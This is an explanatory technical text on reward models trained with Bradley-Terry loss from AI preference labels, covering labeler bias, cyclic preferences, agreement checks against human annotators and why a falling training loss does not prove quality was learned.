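| Model's probability for the usual winner | Margin | Expected loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.531 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

The last three models order every pair correctly, so they would have the same accuracy, which measures only the order. But the overconfident one has a higher loss than a model that scores all responses equally, because loss measures how well the predicted probabilities match the labels.

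An average agreement rate is not enough to calculate the entropy floor, because the labeler may be less certain about some pairs than others. Suppose the labeler is certain about 60% of pairs and picks at random on the rest. Its more likely choice has an average probability of 0.8, but the entropy floor is only 0.28. A loss of 0.50 is well above that floor, though it would be the floor for a labeler whose more likely choice had a probability of 0.8 on every pair.

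Converting soft labels to hard ones can also change the target margin. If a developer records A as the winner whenever the labeler's probability exceeds 0.5, a pair with a soft label of 0.65 always gets the same hard label, so its target probability becomes 1 and its target margin becomes infinite. If the developer instead picks the winner at random, giving A a 65% chance, the target margin stays at 0.62 because the hard labels preserve the labeler's probabilities on average.

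If any scores can match the labels' probabilities exactly, the scores that minimize the expected loss will match them. The margin, or difference between the two responses' scores, then equals the log-odds of the labeler's choice, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes as a standard result for this loss. A trained reward model's margin estimates those log-odds, limited by the amount of data and by what the network can represent.

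### From the labeler's log-odds to quality

Calling the score a measure of quality requires a further premise, that the labeler's log-odds depend on differences in quality and nothing else. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens without it. He writes a labeler's log-odds for a pair as

log-odds = β × (difference in quality) + η

Here β measures how strongly the labeler's choice responds to quality, and η is any tendency unrelated to quality, such as a preference for a familiar format. Xing developed the model for people with limited attention, but the algebra involves only choice probabilities, so it applies to AI labelers too.

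If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the scores measure quality in units that depend on the labeler. A labeler with twice the β produces margins twice as large for the same responses. A margin of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, but those odds could come from a small difference in quality that the labeler detects reliably or a large one that it detects poorly.

A biased labeler's choices can also fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. The labeler from the earlier example picks the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one about 60% of the time. If correctness adds 1.1 to a response's score and the extra length adds 1.5, the short answer scores 1.1 and the long one 1.5, and the margin of −0.4 reproduces the labeler's 40% rate of choosing the short answer. The reward model reaches the entropy floor, and the loss doesn't show that the long answer's entire score comes from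 length and is undeserved.

Xing proves the stronger result that, given suitable biases, any assignment of quality to the responses is compatible with the same choice probabilities. For example, one could call the wrong answers about February excellent and then find values of η that explain why the labeler sometimes rejected them. Only outside information, such as a check by someone who knows the calendar rule, can determine which assignment is correct.

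A probability near 0.5 can mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one contains a serious error that the labeler missed. For example, an AI labeler that hasn't learned the leap-year rule for century years might assign a probability near 0.5 when comparing "28" and "29" as the number of days in February of such a year. The Bradley-Terry loss would then train the reward model to score the two answers alike. This is a particular concern for subtle errors, where a labeler's judgment is most needed but least reliable.

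### Preferences that go round in a circle

The reward model gives each response a single score, so the margins between responses must be consistent with one another. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds multiply, and the model must predict that A beats C with probability 0.84. Real labels may not fit this pattern. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but the reward model has only nine independent score differences to fit them.

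The clearest failure is a cycle. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. A might be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C more complete than A, with a different property deciding each comparison. The three log-odds are each 0.85 and add up to 2.54. The three margins must add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

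(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model learns none of the labeler's preferences, even though the labeler has a clear one on every pair. At equal scores, the labels for A and B push A's score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.2 (0.7 minus 0.5), and the labels for C and A push it down by the same amount. The gradients on B's and C's scores cancel in the same way. The expected loss is 0.693, compared with an entropy floor of 0.611.

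Inconsistent odds can cause errors even without a cycle. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and the labeler prefers the better response more often than not in all three pairs. Let A beat B and C with probability 0.60 each, and let B beat C with probability 0.88. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A. When all pairs are equally common, the fit matches each response's expected number of wins. Over two comparisons each, B has 1.28 expected wins and A has 1.20, because B beats C so often.

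Xing found a larger cyclic component in human votes from Chatbot Arena than chance would explain. Those votes compare whole language models across many prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about single responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The cycles were more common when the outputs were similar in quality or the judge had a strong position bias. Reasoning before the verdict reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Both judges are old. Recent models have weaker position bias, which may have removed some of the cycles, but the effect of reasoning suggests that others would remain.

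Cyclic preferences would not show up in ordinary training data, because a dataset that uses each response in only one comparison cannot contain a cycle. A developer can check for them by sampling triples of responses and having the labeler compare all three pairs in each triple, with each pair shown in both orders.

### Comparisons that the labeler never made

A reward model also implies a probability for pairs that nobody labeled. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these implied probabilities can be very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the labeler compares A and B only with a poor response C, and A beats C 99% of the time while B beats C 98% of the time. The implied probability that A beats B then depends on the difference between two near-certain results.

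If training gives A a 98.01% chance of beating C instead of 99%, the implied chance that A beats B is 0.50. If it gives A a 99.99% chance, the implied chance is 0.995 (the paper gives 0.96, which doesn't match its own formula). Errors of about one percentage point on a labeled pair can therefore move the prediction for an unlabeled pair from a toss-up to near certainty. This happens because of the sigmoid's shape. The margin grows by 0.04 between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, but by more than 5 between 0.98 and 0.9999.

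Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a trained language model behaves this way. They generated data in which one animal beat a second 99% of the time, varied how often the second beat a third, and left out comparisons of the first with the third. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data with direct preference optimization, small changes in the data sometimes moved its preferences from near 0 to near 1. The experiment supports the general concern more than the exact formula, because some jumps happened outside the range the theory predicted and the experiment didn't use a separate reward model.

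They describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping the other predictions stable. Labelers that reason before labeling give near-certain probabilities, which risk making those predictions unstable. Clamping their labels makes the predictions more stable but less informative. For example, if A and B each beat C with a clamped probability of 0.60, the implied probability that A beats B is always 0.50.

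Large margins therefore do not guarantee accurate scores on new kinds of pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses. Training on two safety datasets produced average margins above 10 but accuracies of only 74% and 75%. Training on SHP produced a smaller average margin, 8.8, but an accuracy of 78%, apparently because its comparisons covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

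### When the winners and losers have different authors

Some developers skip the judging step. They take the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model, and assume the strong model's response is better. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns if the two models write their responses independently, given the prompt.

Let p₊(y) be the probability that the strong model writes response y, and p₋(y) the probability that the weak model does. A pair of texts a and b could have arisen in two ways. Either the strong model wrote a and the weak model wrote b, or the reverse. The odds that a is the chosen response are therefore

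(p₊(a) × p₋(b)) / (p₊(b) × p₋(a))

The logarithm of these odds splits into one term for a minus the same term for b. That is exactly the form of a Bradley-Terry margin, so the ideal score is

r(y) = ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

This score measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the text. Quality raises the score only where it helps to identify the author. Suppose the strong model answers correctly 90% of the time and the weak model 60%, the strong model uses a heading 60% of the time and the weak model 20%, and correctness and headings are unrelated within each model. If the reward model could detect only these two features, the ideal scores would be as follows.

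| Response | Ideal score |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a heading | 1.50 |
| Correct, without a heading | −0.29 |
| Wrong, with a heading | −0.29 |
| Wrong, without a heading | −2.08 |

A heading raises the score exactly as much as a correct answer does. The reward model would therefore score the short, correct answer about February no higher than the long, wrong one with a heading. This would happen without any error in training, and the model would predict which response came from the strong model as accurately as these features allow.

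The Bradley-Terry formula fits this data perfectly, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest using separate "good" and "bad" generators to guarantee such a fit. They also proved the converse, that for any preferences the formula can represent, some pair of independent generators would produce the same probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit whether the labels came from careful judgment or from a rule about who wrote the text.

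The guarantee fails when the two responses depend on each other, for example when a developer creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Training then finds the closest probabilities that a set of scores can produce. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula could represent the preferences and by 6.6 when it could not. Editing can still make better training data. If an edit corrects the error and leaves the heading alone, the heading no longer helps identify the chosen response.

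### When a correct order is enough

Several of these problems concern the size of the margins, and Sun and colleagues argue that the size often doesn't matter. Developers use reward models to find good responses, and they only need the correct ordering for that. If the learned score always rises when the true score rises, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency, both scores rank the same response highest. Best-of-N selection would return the same response whether the reward model used the true scores, their cubes or any other transformation that keeps the order.

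If this is right, developers do not need the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from a single response whether the labeler chose or rejected it, and used the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using existing reward models as simulated labelers and selecting the best of 500 responses. The classifiers usually selected better responses and were less affected by noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

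The argument is convincing for best-of-N selection, the method used to test it. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which raises a policy's average score. Suppose a bad response scores 0, a fair one 1 and an excellent one 3. A policy that always writes fair responses averages 1, and a policy that writes bad and excellent ones equally often averages 1.5. Replacing each score with its square root keeps the order of the responses but changes the averages to 1 and 0.87, so the first policy now has the higher average. This wouldn't matter if a policy could always write excellent responses, but real policies have limited abilities, and developers usually penalize them for drifting from their starting model. Multiplying every score by ten also keeps the order, but it makes that penalty ten times weaker relative to the scores.

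Order consistency also requires an assumption about the labeler, but a weaker one, because the labeler's log-odds no longer have to be proportional to differences in quality. Sun and colleagues assume that the labeler is never more likely to choose the worse response than the better one, however small the difference between them, and that it becomes more reliable as the difference grows. A labeler that picks the long, wrong answer about February 60% of the time violates this assumption, and a reward model that learns that labeler's preferences perfectly will score the wrong answer above the better one.

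## Checking agreement with human labels

Developers usually check whether an AI labeler prefers the better responses by collecting human labels on some of the same pairs. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels match, with no correction for chance. Developers first round soft labels to hard ones, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

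Two labelers who flipped coins would agree on half of all pairs, which makes 78% agreement less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a labeler has covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each picked the first response at their usual rate but ignored what was in each pair. If both pick the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Agreement of 78% then gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56. On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but these names are only conventions.

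Kappa can mislead if the order of the responses isn't random. Suppose a file always lists the human's choice first and the AI labeler picks the first response on 78% of pairs. The labeler agrees with the human on 78% of pairs, but chance agreement is also 1 × 0.78 + 0 × 0.22 = 0.78, so kappa is zero. Shuffling the order would change kappa even if the labeler still chose the same responses, so developers should shuffle before calculating kappa.

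The same formula can show how much agreement a shared habit would produce. If people choose the longer response on 70% of pairs and the labeler does so on 80%, the two would agree on 62% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. With 62% as the baseline, 78% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.42.

Some developers report a correlation between the AI's scores and human scores, which is a weaker check than measuring agreement. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45. They also had 54 language models grade answers against a reference answer. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual people about as well as the people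 agreed with one another. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, which is too high a target for most preference labels because grading against a reference answer is easier than choosing between two open-ended responses.

Any agreement figure from a sample also needs a confidence interval. For agreement p on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 78% agreement on 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 74% and 82%. The corresponding kappa is between 0.49 and 0.63. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If some pairs share a prompt, the real margin is wider than this calculation gives, because those pairs provide less information than the same number from different prompts.

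### Agreement and accuracy in the PaLM 2 experiments

Lee and colleagues compared their AI labelers' preferences with human preferences on three tasks, then tested reward models on held-out human preferences. The table gives the labeler's agreement with humans under the best prompt for each task, and the accuracy of reward models trained on each kind of label.

| Task | Labeler-human agreement | Model-human accuracy, trained on human labels | Model-human accuracy, trained on AI labels |
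|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The labeler's 78.0% agreement on summaries doesn't show that it matched human reliability, even though Stiennon and colleagues estimated human-human agreement on that dataset at 73% to 77%. Annotators marked their preferences on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the annotator was confident. The human estimate comes from the dataset without this filter, and two people would probably agree more often on the filtered pairs as well.

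The choice of prompt adds a smaller bias. The researchers tried up to eleven prompts per task and reported the best score on the same 3,000 to 4,000 pairs they had used to compare the prompts, which favors prompts that scored well by chance. Their best prompts beat the plainest one by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Labeler size mattered far more. On summaries, PaLM 2 L reached 78.0% agreement, PaLM 2 S 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered PaLM 2 L's agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

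On every task, reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences better than those trained on AI labels, by 2.4 to 8.2 points. They had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same annotation projects. A model trained on those labels can learn the annotators' habits as well as their better judgments, and both raise its accuracy on the test labels.

Higher labeler-human agreement did not always lead to a more accurate reward model. On summaries, labels from the plainest prompt matched human choices 76.1% of the time and produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy. Labels from the best prompt, which asked for reasoning first, matched 78.0% of the time but produced a model with 74.2% accuracy. Reasoning may have made the soft labels too extreme, as it did in Anthropic's experiments, but the experiment did not test this.

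### Why agreement does not chain

As an earlier example showed, model-human accuracy can't be calculated from labeler-human agreement and model-labeler accuracy alone, because it also depends on which pairs the reward model orders differently from its labeler.

Suppose the labeler matches humans on 78% of held-out pairs and the reward model matches the labeler on 85%. With only two responses to choose from, the reward model can agree with the human in two ways. Both it and the human can agree with the labeler, or both can disagree with the labeler, in which case they must have picked the same response. If the labeler's departures from the human and the model's departures from the labeler are independent, the model-human accuracy is

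0.78 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.696

On balanced pairs, the two kappa values multiply to give 0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39. The combined accuracy of 69.6% is lower than either of the accuracies used to calculate it.

Without independence, let w be the share of the model's departures that fall on pairs where the labeler had disagreed with the human. Each of these brings the model back into agreement with the human, and every other departure takes it out of agreement. The accuracy is therefore

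0.78 + 0.15 × (2w − 1)

The reward model matches humans on 63% of pairs when w is 0 and on 93% when w is 1. It predicts human choices better than its labeler does whenever w is above one half.

Random labeling mistakes tend to raise w, because the reward model cannot copy them on new pairs. Consistent mistakes tend to lower it, because the model learns to repeat them.

Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 labeler, matched human choices on 62.7% of summary pairs, while a reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4%. The reward model may have avoided many of the labeler's mistakes. Many of them came from position bias, which a reward model cannot copy because it scores each response alone. The labeler's figure comes from the filtered pairs, which were presumably easier, so the true improvement may have been larger.

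Raising model-labeler accuracy from 85% to 95% narrows the possible range for model-human accuracy to 73–83%. If the model matched the labeler perfectly, its accuracy against human labels would be exactly 78%, the same as the labeler's.

### Weak categories and hard pairs

Overall agreement is an average, so it can look acceptable even when the labels in one part of the dataset are useless. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had people check up to 500 labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo in each category of prompt, leaving out ties. The labels were correct for 78% of open questions, 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last of which is indistinguishable from guessing. In a dataset with four open questions for every multiple-choice one, overall accuracy would still be 72%.

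The researchers found that the labeler favored detailed and attractively written responses even when it should have judged them on correctness. When they had it check each response's final answer against a known solution before comparing the reasoning, accuracy rose to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and current models solve such problems far more reliably. They will be weak in different categories, which developers can find only by breaking down the results by type of prompt in their own data.

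Difficulty can vary just as much within a category. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the confidence ratings in the summary dataset that Lee and colleagues had filtered. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labeled the pairs, and its agreement with the human choice fell as the annotators' confidence fell. The accuracy of a smaller reward model trained on AI labels fell too. Keeping only the pairs that annotators were confident about therefore raises the measured agreement.

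Some of this decline must come from the human labels, because an unsure annotator is more likely to pick the worse summary. If annotators chose correctly on only 65% of the hardest pairs, even a perfect labeler would agree with them on only 65% of those pairs. The result shows that human and AI labels are both less reliable on hard pairs, but not how much each contributes to the decline.

How developers create response pairs also affects how hard the pairs are to label. Lin and colleagues use two kinds: pairs sampled at random from one model, which are often hard to tell apart, and pairs made by prompting the model for one good response and one bad one. A labeler that does well on the second kind may do much worse on the first. An agreement check should therefore sample from the pairs that will train the reward model, including the hard ones.

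### Rare but important errors

A labeler can also have excellent agreement with human labels and still miss nearly all the errors that matter, if those errors are rare. Tang and Qu (2026) showed this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. Linguists intend one sentence in each pair to be acceptable and the other to be unacceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. In one of them, "James is pleasant to flee from" was meant to be acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but only half the judges agreed.

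Three language models from 2026 judged which sentence in each pair was more natural. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with an unsupported label, while a single human judge caught 47%. A program that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs and catch none of the unsupported labels.

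The exact percentages are uncertain because only 19 pairs were unsupported. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where 112 labels lacked support, the models did better and caught 38% to 46% of the unsupported labels, compared with 50% for one person. The models caught more errors in both languages when asked to rate each sentence separately, but they also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the judges had supported.

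Language models seem to share some mistaken preferences. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Those models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that the main AI check had wrongly flagged than on pairs it had accepted. A study of Dutch sentences using the same procedure found a gap of 13.4 points. If models do share mistaken preferences, an AI labeler may be least likely to notice the errors that a policy is most likely to make, although judging grammar is quite different from judging long responses.

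Suppose 5% of the pairs in a preference dataset contain a long, wrong answer. A labeler could choose that answer every time and still reach 95% agreement if it agreed with humans on all the other pairs. The useful measure is recall on these pairs, the share of serious errors that the labeler catches. A random sample of 500 pairs would contain only about 25 such errors, so developers may have to write more examples.

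### Contested pairs and pooled labels

When several people label each item, researchers often pool their judgments into a majority or median and compare the AI with that. This gives the AI an advantage if its score is then compared with how often two individual people agree. Suppose each of ten annotators independently picks the better response 70% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 58% of pairs. The majority of nine of them picks the better response 90% of the time, so the tenth agrees with that majority on 66%. An AI labeler with the same ability would also reach 66% and appear to beat human-human agreement by eight points.

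*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three software engineering datasets. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and allows for several raters and graded scores. In one dataset, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the ratings differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale. On these contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled ratings was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40.

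The researchers then gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the other five. Human agreement on the contested messages rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap with GPT-4 was small enough to be due to chance. When they instead compared GPT-4 with individual raters, it had a small lead of 0.07.

Choosing items because people disagree on them can also make an AI look better than the human raters, because it lowers the raters' agreement with one another. In a dataset of code summaries with three raters each, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median was above 0.40 on summaries where all three gave different scores for content. The raters' agreement with one another was close to zero because those summaries were selected for disagreement. He et al. repeated the analysis with a human rater in the AI's place, using only the other two raters' scores to select contested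 summaries. The human's apparent lead over those two was 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo over the same two raters.

Across all items, the best AI judge from each original study scored below the held-out human on every criterion, although the difference for code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. They used prompts written for those older models, which may have lowered their scores. They may also have judged better than the older models in ways that the raters didn't share, which an agreement score would not show.

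### The alternative annotator test

These comparisons don't establish how close to human performance is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, each labeled by several annotators. For preference labels, it works as follows.

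1. Leave out one annotator. On each pair, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the AI labeler and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Give the AI labeler a win on the pair if its count is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a win if theirs is at least as high as the AI's. Both win when the counts are equal.
3. Calculate each side's share of wins. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the extra cost of human labels.
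4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the AI labeler as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three experts label 100 pairs, and the AI labeler and the first expert disagree on 30 of them. The other two experts both side with the AI on 8 of these pairs and with the first expert on 12, and they split on 10. Counting the 70 agreements as ties, the AI wins or ties on 88% of all pairs and the first expert on 92%. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The AI passes against this expert with ε = 0.2 (t = −3.6, p < 0.001) but fails with ε = 0.1 (t = −1.3, p = 0.09).

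The AI did slightly worse than the expert in both cases, so passing means only that the AI isn't worse by more than the allowed margin. The developer has to decide whether a loss of up to that margin is worth the savings, ideally before seeing the results.

The researchers applied the test to six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations between a user and an AI system. MT-Bench was also the dataset most like the training data for a reward model. The experts agreed with one another on only 66% of the comparisons, and GPT-4o matched their majority on 68%. No model passed on MT-Bench, even with an allowance of 0.2. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about current labelers, but it does show that a model can succeed at other annotation tasks and still fail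 at labeling preferences.

Disagreement among the annotators makes the test harder to pass, because the remaining annotators' labels are an inconsistent standard. Weak annotators can make it easier, because the AI is compared only with them. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise reporting who the annotators were and how well they agreed. They also prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal labeler under this test always predicts the majority vote, so a labeler loses points when it is right and most annotators are wrong.

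### Are human labels a proper standard?

Preference labels are supposed to record what people want from a response, and people's own judgments are the most direct source for that. This is a strong argument for checking AI labels against human ones on matters of taste, tone and usefulness, but a weaker one on matters of fact. If someone prefers a response because they wrongly believe that every fourth year is a leap year, their label reflects a factual error that a reward model should not learn.

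The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the AI labeler or the human makes more errors. If the AI picks the better response 95% of the time and the human 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 77% of pairs. The rate would be the same if the human were right 95% of the time and the AI 80%. Where an answer can be checked, checking it shows who is wrong better than collecting more human labels would. The reference answers in the study by Li and colleagues served this purpose.

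A more radical objection is that some human labels do not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers to questions on which they had no settled opinion, and gave different answers months later. They divide labels into four types:

- **Non-attitudes**, where the person has no preference but answers because the task demands it.
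- **Constructed preferences**, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- **Measurement artifacts**, which come from a faulty or misunderstood task.
- **Genuine preferences**, which stay much the same over time and under different wordings.

Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about the South African president. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same prompt and response more than once, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

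A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests had equivalent meanings, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For example, one annotator gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request with the same meaning.

Such inconsistency can bias labels even after averaging. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily have screened these people out beforehand.

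This evidence is only a limited case against preference labels. It comes from scores for single items, and choosing between two responses side by side is often easier. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate inconsistent ratings but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The PluriHarms comparison covers only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent labels would improve a reward model.

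Supporters of the usual practice can reply that variable choices still contain information. A person who would choose A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which a soft label of 0.75 records accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reading is often right for constructed preferences, but they object to applying it to people who have no preference, or whose choices depend on wording or order.

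Agreement checks can still be useful if the critics are right, but the scores have to be read against a maximum below 100%. Suppose annotators have no preference on 20% of pairs and choose at random. A labeler's expected agreement is then at most 90%, because it will match half of the random choices on average and at best all of the others. A labeler with 78% agreement overall would match the annotators on 85% of the pairs where they had a preference.

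Asking the same people to label some pairs again gives an estimate of this ceiling. It does not reveal consistent differences in how people interpret the question, such as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Interviews or clearer instructions address those differences better.

### What a good agreement check reports

A developer with 100,000 AI-labeled pairs could keep 500 random ones out of training and have three people label each, without showing them the AI's choice. A useful report on that sample would include:

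- **The people and the pairs.** Who the annotators were, what instructions they followed, how the developer chose the pairs, and whether any filter removed difficult ones or ties.
- **A fair human comparison.** The labeler's average agreement with individual annotators, next to the annotators' average agreement with one another on the same pairs. Both need confidence intervals, and the annotators' consistency on repeated pairs belongs beside them.
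- **Results by category and difficulty.** Four categories of 125 pairs each would have margins of about seven points, which is enough to expose a labeler that is guessing in one of them. Pairs that divided the annotators should stay in the report as a separate group.
- **Recall on serious errors.** This requires a separate set of pairs with known mistakes. If the labeler caught 80% of 50 such errors, the margin would be about 11 points.
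- **All three comparisons on the same pairs.** Scoring the 500 pairs with the reward model as well gives model-labeler and model-human accuracy, and shows whether the model's departures from the labeler corrected mistakes or added new ones.

The developer should choose the labeler's prompt using pairs other than those used to measure agreement, so that a lucky choice does not inflate the final figures. A later section covers how the human labels can also help correct the AI labels. The individual judgments are worth publishing along with the averages, because He and colleagues could test the apparent superiority of AI judges only where earlier researchers had released each person's ratings.

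## Why a falling training loss does not show that quality was learned

Checking a reward model against human judgment takes annotators and time. The training loss costs nothing extra, because the software calculates it at every step, and it nearly always goes down. Developers can easily take that fall as evidence that the reward model has learned to tell good responses from bad ones. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

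1. The training loss fell.
2. The loss falls only if the reward model predicts the preference labels better.
3. A reward model can predict the labels better only by learning what makes a response good.
4. Therefore, the reward model learned what makes a response good.

Anyone can confirm that the loss fell by looking at the graph. The trouble lies in the two steps from there to the conclusion.

### A lower loss with the same ordering

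A reward model could get better at predicting the labels by ordering more pairs as the labeler did, or only by giving the labels higher probabilities on average. The loss measures the probabilities. Suppose a model orders eight of ten training pairs as the labeler did and reverses the other two, and training then changes its margins as follows.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on each of the eight correctly ordered pairs | 1 | 3 |
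| Loss on each of those pairs | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Margin on each of the two wrongly ordered pairs | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Loss on each of those pairs | 0.798 | 0.913 |
| Mean loss over all ten pairs | 0.410 | 0.221 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The mean loss falls by almost half, but the model still gets the same two pairs wrong, and by a wider margin than before. The mean falls because the eight easy pairs reduce the total loss by more than these two increase it.

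Tripling every score of the earlier model would have a similar effect. The margins would become 3 and −0.6, and the mean loss would fall to 0.246, but the order of the responses would not change.

Larger margins can still be an improvement. The earlier model gives its preferred response an average probability of 0.69, which is underconfident for a model that is right on 80% of pairs. The later model's average is 0.88, which is overconfident. The training loss falls throughout, so it does not show when the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

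In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) saw margins grow like this when they trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons of dialogue responses. As training went on, most of the predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, on both training and validation pairs. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled such data only about 63% of the time, so near-certainty was rarely justified.

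They also describe "reward inflation", in which scores rose and the training loss fell while the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. Higher scores alone could not have lowered the loss, because it depends only on that gap. Presumably the steady gap was measured on validation pairs, while the gap on training pairs kept growing.

### Fitting labels that contain nothing to learn

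A network can improve its predictions on the training data by memorizing the labels of individual examples, so better predictions there do not show that it has learned to recognize quality.

The classic demonstration is an image-recognition experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took a collection of small photographs in ten categories and gave each training photograph a random category. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned to classify every training photograph as labeled, but it was right on 9.8% of new photographs, about the same as guessing. The same network trained on the real labels also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it was right on 86% of new ones.

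The researchers didn't have to adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only slightly longer. The networks could fit random labels even when random pixels replaced the photographs. In a larger experiment with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of the random labels. A perfect training result therefore did not show whether a network had learned to recognize objects or had learned nothing useful about new images.

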